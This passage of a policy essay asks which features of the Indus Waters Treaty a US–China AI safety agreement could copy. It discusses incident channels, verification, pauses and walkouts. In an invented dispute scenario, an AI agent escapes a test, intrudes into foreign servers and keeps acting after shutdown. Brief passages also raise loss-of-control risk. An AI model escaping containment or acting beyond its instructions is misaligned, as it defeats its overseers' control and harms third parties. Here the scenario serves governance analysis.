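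She may be overestimating how much other governments care. Still, the award takes away one of India's arguments. Until August 2026, India could describe the lawfulness of abeyance as an open question because no international court had ruled on it (Hussain, 2026, *Pakistan wins Indus waters battle at The Hague, but India threat remains*). India must now attack the Court instead of defending the suspension. Uttam Kumar Sinha, the Indian analyst, describes this as a move from contesting the treaty's meaning to contesting the authority of its procedure for settling disputes. That could hurt India, which has accepted arbitration in other cases and may want its own opponents to respect the results.

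Any effect of the ruling on lenders is speculative. A foreign bank considering a loan for a new Indian dam on the Chenab would have to consider a tribunal's finding that the treaty's design limits still bind India, but India can avoid needing such a loan by paying for the dam itself. The World Bank seems unlikely to apply pressure, since its president, Ajay Banga, said in 2025 that it had "no role to play", even as he denied that the treaty was suspended.

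The award could matter more if the two governments ever negotiate. Pakistan can insist that the 1960 terms apply until a new treaty replaces them, so India would have to offer something in return for each change. Pakistan can also argue that India owes compensation for harm caused by the suspension, though it would have to prove the losses without India's reservoir records. Meanwhile, India can keep building plants, and no award can reverse the bargaining power it gains from each one it finishes.

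India says the World Bank created the Court illegally, but it cannot easily say the same of the expert, Lino, because it requested his appointment and successfully defended his powers in January 2025. If he finds fault with Ratle in July 2027, India will have only the abeyance as a reason to ignore him.

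## Which features of the treaty could an AI safety agreement between rivals copy?

The United States and China have no treaty on AI safety. By early December 2026 they had agreed that humans should control certain military decisions, opened an official dialogue on AI, and promised each other a channel for reporting incidents. Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison of such contacts with the Indus treaty, so the case for copying any part of the treaty has to be inferred from its history and that of the contacts.

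### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China began formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. The delegations were badly matched, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese team included political and foreign-policy officials. A newsletter article, Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, suggests that the two sides also had different aims, with China seeing the talks as part of a wider effort to steady relations, much like earlier climate talks, and the United States wanting a specialized channel for managing risk.

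That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts that the Geneva channel did not survive the change of US administration. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without an official dialogue.

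President Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start AI talks again. Officials held the first session in September, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments formally established the dialogue, scheduled another session for November and agreed to create the incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their announcements side by side. The two match almost word for word, except that the American one uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence".

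A near-accident may have encouraged the September talks between the US and China. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, retells a CNN report that a US military analyst had used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. A senior analyst reread the report and stopped a boarding operation when aircraft were already in the air. CNN published the story two days before the talks, and the commentator infers a connection from the dates. Neither government has confirmed one, and the leaders had already agreed to a dialogue in May.

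US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the American aims on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This would go further than the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons. But Bessent described the agreement loosely, referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", which would make very different rules.

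The rivalry continued throughout. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, and Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. It is unclear whether the dialogue's November session took place; on 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. The incident channel is so far little more than a promise. A week before the Caixin article, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

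Unofficial contacts have been steadier. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. One of its American participants said in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that it rests on mutual interest rather than trust.

### Which technical work can rivals share?

Rivals may hesitate to work together on AI safety because the work could help the other side. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging each kind of work by four risks. The work might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival an opening to do damage. The paper applies this test to four areas.

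| Area | Example of joint work | A main danger | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm how much computing power a developer used to train a model | A hidden flaw could let one side fake compliance | Less challenging |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments or firms could bend the standard in their own favour | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers for safety research | One side could misuse them or tamper with them | More challenging |
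| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do | Techniques that draw out a model's full abilities can also improve it | More challenging |

Verification suits an agreement between rivals because it can be limited to claims that both sides already know about. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so that observers see only what the treaty intends. Protocols are also suitable because they mostly contain what everybody already knows.

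These are reasoned judgements rather than measurements, and they cover only the risks of cooperation, so cooperating in an area could be safe and still do little good. They still help in assessing the current talks. An incident channel needs a shared definition of an incident, which is one of the easier tasks. Bessent's exchange on testing is closer to evaluations, where the other side may learn how to build a dangerous ability from a good test for it.

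In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls such exchanges "delicate but doable". He would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. If that seemed too risky, he would have the two sides discuss general approaches to testing. Discussing testing is more practical, since nobody can reliably work out such percentages before sharing a technique.

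### Separate systems and a standing commission

The treaty's separate management of the rivers carries over well to AI safety. In 1954 the World Bank gave up on joint management of the Indus basin and proposed that each country run its own rivers. Sheehan recommends a similar approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer for its own reasons, and the two would share warnings and testing practices without waiting for a binding deal. A jointly owned computing cluster for safety research, which Bucknall and colleagues discuss, would be closer to Lilienthal's jointly run river, because two governments that distrust each other would have to operate it together.

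An AI safety agreement could not copy the treaty's division of rights. Link canals ended Pakistan's dependence on Indian headworks, but no allocation of AI could make two countries independent of each other in this way, because a system that escapes control in one can attack computers in the other. They can agree on things that neither will do, as in Lima, but each must then keep trusting or checking the other. The treaty's division of the Eastern Rivers required much less trust or checking once the canals were finished.

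A small standing commission is the most promising feature to copy. The nearest counterpart is the new dialogue, which so far consists of meetings between senior officials who also have other duties. The Geneva channel disappeared when an administration changed, whereas the Indus treaty requires each government to keep a commissioner in post, whoever is in power. The commissioners stayed in contact after the 1971 war, while the embassies were closed. Under the treaty, a commissioner should also ordinarily be a senior engineer, and a similar rule might have prevented the mismatch in Geneva.

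The two countries could keep the senior dialogue for policy and give the incident reports to permanent technical staff. One argument for leaving AI with the trade negotiators is that Bessent has direct access to the president, which a pair of engineers would lack. The Indus commissioners could never settle anything that their governments wanted to keep open. But an incident channel mainly has to work in a crisis, and a body inside the trade talks could stop meeting over a tariff.

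### Notice and data

The treaty requires India to notify Pakistan of new plants, but the United States and China have no similar duty to notify each other of new AI models. China requires domestic developers to register and test models, as Sheehan describes. Caixin's commentary argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

An AI agreement could copy the treaty's duty of notice only in a weaker form. The treaty requires six months of notice, in which time a new model can become outdated, and developers guard their plans even from competitors in their own country. A government might accept a few days' notice of a release, with a list of the dangerous abilities the developer had tested for. Large data centres are more like dams, since they take time to build and are hard to hide. Verification research already covers ways to confirm where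 data centres are and what equipment they contain.

However, people can tell much less about future use from a data centre than from a dam. The same chips can run a safety test and train a hacking system on the same day, so AI hardware has no good equivalent yet of the treaty's limits on dam design.

Routine data exchange would be easier to copy. The planned incident channel is the nearest AI counterpart, and the Chinese side seems to want detailed rules for it. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says negotiators should settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a country fails to report. It also argues that nothing else can be coordinated without a common definition of "major risk".

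Regular reports, like the treaty's monthly river data, would be better than a hotline used only in a crisis. Staff on both sides would learn what a normal message looks like, and a minor report would cause less alarm. The reports would also provide new information, because today's public databases of AI incidents depend on news articles, as Bucknall and colleagues point out. But neither country could check most of what it received. Pakistan, by contrast, could still read its own gauges at Marala when India stopped sending data. The two AI powers could start with reports on models that the other side can download or use, and can therefore test.

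### Judges, money and the exit

The treaty divides disputes between an engineer and a court. US–China contacts on AI have no such division, though there is an early sign that they may need one. Huxiu reports that the two governments have not settled who decides whether an incident is a "serious national security threat", and that China does not want one side to define the term alone. An engineer could establish whether a system left its test environment, but whether that threatened national security is partly a political judgement, which no government is likely to leave to an outsider.

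The split would therefore be useful if the agreement limited experts to questions of fact. The agreement would also have to fix the flaw that left the Ratle dispute with two rival procedures. A single official could decide within days whether a case is technical, and no other procedure would start until then.

An outside body to appoint the experts would be hard to find. The World Bank had dealings with both India and Pakistan, but no institution has a similar position with the United States and China, and Trump's rejection of global regulation makes a United Nations body an unlikely choice. The two countries have accepted joint scientific work before, as two of about 30 countries that took part in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, whose interim version came out in May 2024. Under the treaty, lots are drawn among outside office-holders when India and Pakistan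 cannot agree on umpires. The United States and China could similarly approve a list of experts before any case arose and choose from it by lot, without an appointing body. They might still struggle to find enough people with the right knowledge and no ties to an AI company or either government.

An AI agreement could not copy the outside money that gave India a reason to comply in 1965, because nobody lends to both the United States and China on a scale that would affect their AI policies. The obvious substitute is access to American chips, but the US trade representative kept chip controls off the September agenda, according to Huxiu. Sheehan would keep them off permanently, because he doubts that a government will do serious safety work as a grudging concession. If he is right, the agreement has to depend on each side wanting the other's warnings.

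The last feature is the ban on unilateral exit in Article XII. The Lima statement and the Shenzhen understanding are declarations by leaders, so there is nothing to exit from. Two governments could easily copy the ban, but it did not stop India from suspending the treaty in 2025. It would also suit AI badly, because rules about AI could be out of date in two years, whereas India's complaint that it could not change the 1960 treaty without Pakistan's consent took decades to become acute. A fixed term with regular reviews would fit better. The Court of Arbitration's ruling of June 2025 suggests one clause worth keeping, which would require a country that suspends the agreement to see pending cases through.

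### A disputed notification, step by step

Suppose two AI powers create a commission for AI incidents and tests of dangerous capabilities. Each appoints one commissioner with a small technical staff. An annex defines serious incidents, which include an AI agent entering computers abroad without instructions from anyone. The deadlines and events in this example are invented.

A developer in one country (the "home state") finds that an agent has escaped from a test and entered a foreign server. The developer shuts it down after six hours, and the home state's commissioner reports a minor, contained incident. Network records in the other country (the "affected state") show intrusions into 40 servers over nine days, most of them after the shutdown.

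| Day | What happens in the AI case | How the Indus treaty handles that stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer discovers the escape and shuts the agent down | No equivalent |
| 3 | The home state sends its notice | India gives at least six months' notice of a plant |
| 10 | The affected state sends a query, with its network records | Pakistan has three months to object |
| 24 | The commissioners fail to agree | The Commission has no deadline |
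| 31 | The two sides fail to agree on an expert, so a lottery picks one | After a month the World Bank can appoint |
| 61 | The expert decides | No deadline; the Baglihar decision came 25 months after Pakistan asked for an expert |

The affected state has to show its own evidence on day 10, because otherwise either country could use queries to look for the other's secrets. The home state replies that a human criminal who had found the agent's stolen password carried out the later intrusions. Whether that is true is a question of fact, so it can go to an expert.

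The affected state also demands the results of the dangerous-capability tests on the agent's model. The home state answers that the agreement covers only testing methods. Because the two states disagree about what the text means, the question goes to their governments. The expert's deadline stays the same while they consider it.

Most of the evidence is in the developer's records, which the home state will not hand to a rival. The expert therefore reads them on the home state's premises and reports only the answers to three agreed questions:

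- Did the agent, or a copy of it, cause the later intrusions?
- Could the developer have known about them by day 3?
- Did the event meet the annex's definition of a serious incident?

In the Indus cases, India has to prove that a disputed design complies. In an AI dispute, the developer's home state should likewise have to prove its account, since it holds the records. If it refuses access, the expert should decide on the affected state's evidence. Michel Lino, the neutral expert, had no power to stop India pouring concrete at Ratle while he considered the design. The expert in an AI dispute should be able to order the developer to preserve its records from the first day.

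If the expert finds that a copy of the agent survived, the home state must send a full report on a serious incident, including what the developer has changed. Nobody can force it to do so, just as nobody can enforce an Indus award. But the affected state can withhold its own reports until the home state's report arrives. Pakistan never had anything as useful to withhold from India.

A dispute over a capability test would be much harder to settle. The home state might report that a new model cannot help design a pathogen, when the affected state has found a prompting technique that makes it do so. To prove this, the affected state would have to reveal the technique, which the home state's developers could use to make their models more capable. Pakistan revealed nothing sensitive when it showed India its pondage calculations. An expert could test the technique in private, but the affected state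 would still have to trust the expert with it. An agreement that covered incidents first and added capability tests later would be more likely to survive its first dispute.

### Where water is a poor guide

India and Pakistan can both measure river flow, so their engineers can agree on how many cubic metres a second reach the border even if they argue about the right pondage for a dam. An AI model's abilities are harder to measure because the results depend on the tester's skill, and a new technique can reveal an ability that nobody had noticed. Methods for checking computing power are more promising, but Bucknall and colleagues describe them as nascent, and such methods would not show what a model can do.

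AI also changes much faster than a river basin. Lafitte could spend nearly two years on Baglihar because the dam would stand for decades, and the Court could still protect Pakistan's position at Ratle a decade after the dispute began. If a ruling on an AI model took two years, the developer would probably have withdrawn the model by then. Positions in the industry shift just as quickly. Huxiu reports that in September 2025 American models handled 76 per cent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service through which programmers use many companies' models. A year later Chinese models there handled about three times as much as American ones. Traffic on one service is a rough measure of the industry, but the change shows how soon an agreement based on today's balance could look unfair to one side.

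India is upstream of Pakistan on nearly every river the treaty covers, so most of the treaty's duties fall on India. Neither the United States nor China is simply upstream of the other in AI. The United States controls the supply of the most advanced chips, much as India controls gates on the Chenab, but China is building its own chips, as Pakistan built its link canals. Bessent thinks they are "probably many years behind". The gap in software is smaller. Huxiu cites Stanford's 2026 index, in which the best American model would beat the best Chinese one in only about 55 per cent of head-to-head comparisons.

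Some of the treaty's features are easier to copy for AI because both countries develop systems that could cause harm abroad. Each has warnings that the other wants, and a duty to report would fall on both. The same symmetry makes restraint harder. India neither gained nor lost water by letting Pakistan inspect a dam, but an AI developer that pauses to answer a rival's query may fall behind that rival during the pause.

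Private companies would complicate an AI agreement. India's government can order its state hydropower company to open a site or hand over drawings. In the United States, the records of an AI incident belong to the developer, which may fear lawsuits or lost customers more than a diplomatic complaint. To promise China a report within three days, the US government would first need the legal power to get one from the developer within two.

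## Would an AI safety agreement that never widened be worth having?

An agreement on AI incidents and testing could work as intended and still leave the United States and China racing to build stronger systems, because it would include no capability restraint, meaning an agreed limit on how powerful AI systems may become or how fast anyone develops them. The Indus treaty similarly gave Pakistan a dependable water supply for decades but left Kashmir unsettled. Some people would welcome that outcome for AI because it would limit how bad the rivalry could get, while others suspect it would give both countries cover to keep racing.

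### The case for a floor

Sheehan wants the United States and China to work on safety in parallel, and he treats a binding agreement as a bonus. American officials cannot rely on a Chinese assurance that Beijing is testing for some risk. But he also values talks because, he argues, a long technical discussion often makes it obvious whether the other side has thought hard about the risk.

Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, also asks for visibility and considers trust unrealistic. Both writers worry that leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions will assume there are none and cut their own. Scott Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), goes further and sees narrowness as a merit. He rejects any trade of American chips for Chinese safety measures and considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition "neither realistic nor desirable".

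Chinese scholars also see value in a minimal agreement. Xiao wants practical cooperation alongside competition. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in the newsletter article *China US launch AI dialogue* recommends cooperating in narrow areas where both countries plainly share a risk, and warns that one government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A channel for reporting incidents would be most valuable then, because a quick message from the country where the system runs would give the other government something to check before it retaliated, even though it would not prove the incident was an accident.

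The Cold War offers a precedent for safety help between enemies. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonation. The arms race went on, but neither country wanted the other's weapons to go off by mistake. The Americans could explain the early devices without revealing weapons secrets.

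Former American officials offer a more self-interested reason to talk. They told the South China Morning Post that safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say little.

Even a narrow agreement may cover less than its supporters hope. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked seven former officials and six participants in unofficial AI dialogues to rate twelve possible topics for government talks. His *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports that both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The dialogue participants were more hopeful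 about nearly every topic. Kimmel recruited both groups largely through his own contacts, so the results are weak evidence, though the more pessimistic group was the one that had negotiated with China.

### The case that it is cover

Officials who meet regularly can make the public think someone is handling the problem. Politicians then face less pressure to impose limits, and the companies carry on. Few writers make exactly this criticism of the US–China talks, but two very different groups come close.

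According to Kimmel, China hawks in Washington suspect that either government might use talks as a substitute for action, whether to fill out a summit statement, look responsible or stall binding rules. He cites a 2015 agreement in which the United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking with the intent of helping their own companies. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, and Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable.

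Advocates of a halt object instead that narrow measures do not address the main danger. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that a halt is the only acceptable answer to the risk of losing control of AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that several leading models had already passed in 2025.

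They also argue that delay makes a halt harder. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to about a third each year, so inspectors would have to watch clusters of chips about a ninth the size after two years and a twenty-seventh after three. *The Closing Window* (2026) likewise examines whether governments that later came to see AI development as unacceptably dangerous would still be able to restrict it.

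A badly run slowdown could also backfire. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a long US–China slowdown called Plan A. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that an ineffective pause can use up political will while chips accumulate for a faster race later. It puts the chance of a great future at 20 per cent with no slowdown, 50 per cent with a crude one and 95 per cent with a well-run one. These are personal guesses by someone who helped write the plan, but they imply that even a crude slowdown is much better than none.

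Scher and colleagues also accept small steps. They concede that no government is ready for their treaty, and their route to it begins with confidence-building and transparency measures. A narrow agreement can do the damage critics fear only if it displaces a stronger one, and there is currently no stronger one to displace. The risk would be greater after a serious accident, when voters might demand limits and governments could point to a hotline instead of imposing them.

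The Indus record gives limited support to the charge that a narrow agreement gives rivals cover to avoid larger disputes. Nehru and Ayub discussed Kashmir two days after signing the treaty, and their governments returned to it in 1962, so agreeing on water did not stop them from discussing the larger dispute. Technical work even helped with the harder task of limiting nuclear arms, according to Bucknall and colleagues. They cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to check nuclear limits.

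What the agreement covers therefore matters a good deal. Unlike a calendar of meetings, research on how to count chips or confirm what a data centre is doing would be useful to any government that later wanted a limit.

A third objection comes from people who want the United States to win the competition. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, warns that agreements limiting American AI could undermine the peace and security they aim to protect. That is a reason to examine a cap on development closely, but it doesn't apply to an incident channel, which wouldn't limit development.

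### How much extra speed would cancel the benefit?

A simple model puts the two positions on one scale. It is only an illustration, and none of its inputs is an estimate. Let *r* be the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe without an agreement. The agreement removes a share *a* of that risk, but it also multiplies the pace of development by *s*, and the risk rises in proportion. The new yearly risk is:

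*r* × (1 − *a*) × *s*

The agreement does net harm when *s* is greater than 1/(1 − *a*). If it removes 20 per cent of the risk, the break-even value of *s* is 1/0.8, or 1.25, so a 25 per cent faster pace cancels the benefit. The table starts from a yearly risk of 2 per cent.

| Share of risk removed | Yearly risk at the old pace | Yearly risk at a pace 25% faster | Increase in pace that cancels the benefit |
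|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8% | 2.25% | 11% |
| 20% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 25% |
| 40% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 67% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 1.25% | 100% |

Weak agreements are the most vulnerable to the charge of cover, because a small acceleration is enough to wipe out a small benefit.

It is harder to say whether an agreement would speed anyone up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes work by Fudenberg and Koh that gives one theoretical reason to think it would. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing a risk of disaster, and they race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. An agreement that made AI somewhat safer might therefore prolong a race that fear of disaster would otherwise have stopped.

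Visibility could either slow or speed up AI development. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe moves paid more and brought faster progress, but they raised a player's chance of a setback after winning or tying the race. Players who fell behind made more unsafe moves. If governments behave like the players, a candid exchange might calm the country that learns it is ahead and alarm the one that learns it is behind. Sheehan and Thorbecke mainly consider the calming effect.

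Other pressures on the pace of AI development may be much larger. Thorbecke thinks American AI companies feel the fiercest competition from one another, and a channel between two governments would hardly change that. An incident channel alone seems unlikely to speed up development by 25 per cent, though nobody has measured its effect.

The formula also treats speed too simply. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) distinguishes the danger that builds up each month a system of a given ability is in use from the danger that comes with each step to a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. A faster pace means taking the same steps in less time. If all the danger came from the steps, speed would raise the total only by giving researchers less time to learn how to make each one safer.

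Gan's illustrative model makes it possible to see how much this matters. In it, a year of safety research cuts all later danger to about 36 per cent of what it would otherwise have been. Suppose that development takes 18 months at the old pace, in even and equally dangerous steps. At Gan's learning rate, researchers gain 1.55 units of safety knowledge in that time, and the total danger is proportional to:

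(1 − *a*) × *s* × (1 − e^(−1.55/*s*))

With *a* at 20 per cent, the agreement now does net harm only if the pace rises by more than about 57 per cent, compared with 25 per cent in the simple version. The simple formula is the stricter test because it measures risk per year and doesn't account for a faster race lasting fewer years.

Both versions lump all risks together. An incident channel might prevent many accidents but do nothing about a system that escapes human control, which may be the risk that speed increases most. The two camps also disagree mainly about whether a narrow agreement makes later limits more or less likely. The formulas leave that out, so no values of *a* and *s* can settle the disagreement.

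### When one side walks out

A minimum level of cooperation is useful only if it lasts through a crisis. India stopped sending Pakistan river data in response to an attack unrelated to water, and Pakistan, which relied on the data, lost more than India did.

China has used talks with the United States in a similar way, suspending those on climate change and nuclear weapons because of disputes over Taiwan. Kimmel recalls that after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended climate talks and a series of military and law-enforcement dialogues. In July 2024, China's foreign ministry announced that it had suspended talks on arms control and non-proliferation because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

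The Indus case differs in some ways. China broke off talks, whereas India stopped performing duties under a treaty in force. China's suspensions also left some room for agreement. In November 2022, about three months after the break, the two presidents agreed to resume climate talks, and a year later they agreed to resume high-level military contacts. Their Lima statement on nuclear weapons came only four months after the arms-control talks stopped. India's suspension, by contrast, has lasted more than nineteen months.

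The suspended talks also had less day-to-day use than the river data. No American farmer or power company depended on them, so China could show its anger with little immediate harm to anyone. This makes ordinary talks easy to cancel. A country would have more to lose by cutting off a more useful channel, but doing so would also put more pressure on whichever country relied on it more. The designers of an AI agreement cannot avoid this trade-off by making the agreement more valuable.

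A channel can fail without being formally suspended. During the Chinese balloon incident of 2023, US defence secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a telephone link the two countries had set up for crises. Kimmel writes that the Chinese military did not connect the call.

Thorbecke wants AI safety talks insulated from the economic contest, but they began as part of the trade talks. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the September agreement also paired the AI incident channel with faster work on military crisis communications. Attaching the AI talks to military talks would be no safer than attaching them to trade talks, since China cut military contacts in 2022. Legal separation offers only limited protection, because India suspended the Indus treaty even though Article XI kept water apart from every other claim.

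### Who would be exposed overnight?

How much a sudden stop hurts depends on what the two countries were doing together.

| Arrangement | What a party loses if the other stops | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of testing methods | Future methods; it keeps those it has learned | Low |
| Incident warnings | Early notice of accidents that begin in the other country | Moderate, and worse for a country with weak monitoring of its own |
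| Shared computers for safety research | Access to machines and unfinished work on the other's territory | High for the visiting side |
| Verified limits on development | Assurance that the rival is standing still | High, because the rival may already have a head start |

Gan's model illustrates the last row. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, partly because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. But installed computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that secretly restarted after two years would need only 5.7 months. The longer a pause lasts, the less time the other side has to respond to a breach. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months even at the start of the pause.

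In Gan's main example, both countries have reason to keep a voluntary pause for 18.9 months. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than either country gains from the pause. If both also carry out matched safety research and can verify it, the limit rises to 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring raises it to 31.8 months. These figures depend on assumed national interests and don't predict real dates. But they suggest that narrow work on safety and verification could make capability restraint easier to sustain, which is an argument for a minimum agreement that even an advocate of a halt could accept.

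Several design choices would limit the damage from a walkout. The two countries could share methods that each can use alone, instead of services that one of them must keep running. Each could keep its own means of detecting intrusions, so that it doesn't depend on the other's warnings. The agreement could also require notice before either side suspends meetings and exempt urgent warnings from any suspension. India's conduct shows that a government may ignore such a clause, so the first two choices matter more, because they work without the other side's goodwill.

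Public and unofficial channels are a further backup. Thorbecke describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed a cyberattack involving an OpenAI agent. Foreign developers could learn from that disclosure without any agreement between governments. Safety research can cross borders in the same way, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that work by one country alone could make every country's practices safer. An agreement is most useful for information that nobody would publish.

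Plan A openly prepares for a walkout. It would put new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where each country could destroy its own machines but could not easily defend them from its rival. If the deal collapsed, both would return to smaller agreed stores of chips. This would remove much of the reward for breaking the deal, but it requires each government to place costly equipment within its rival's reach and to destroy it on time during a crisis. The United States and China would need to trust each other far more than they do now before they could arrange this.

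### Does 65 years mean anything for AI?

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave a median estimate in July 2026 that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If he is roughly right, an agreement signed in 2027 would face its hardest test within two years, and its condition in 2092 would hardly matter.

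*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) finds that most proposed limits on AI are meant to be temporary, because broad limits also forgo the benefits of AI. Under Plan A, the two countries would agree in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Scher and colleagues are a partial exception, since they would keep their halt until AI is safe to develop, which they say could take decades.

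One of Plan A's authors puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50 per cent. If the risk were the same every year, it would be 6.7 per cent a year, and the deal would have an 87 per cent chance of lasting two years and about a 1 per cent chance of lasting 65. It could therefore be far more fragile than the Indus treaty and still serve its purpose, if the dangerous period were short. Assuming a constant risk is optimistic, though, because the temptation to cheat may peak just as AI systems become decisive.

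The treaty's early years are a better guide for an AI agreement than its long life. India still made its payment after the 1965 war, while it was waiting to gain the Eastern Rivers. An AI agreement would need to offer both sides the prospect of a comparable gain from its first months.

The treaty also faced a slower threat than an AI agreement would. India could gain control of the Western Rivers only by building large dams, which takes years. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, so it grows sixteenfold in two years even if everyone obeys the agreement.
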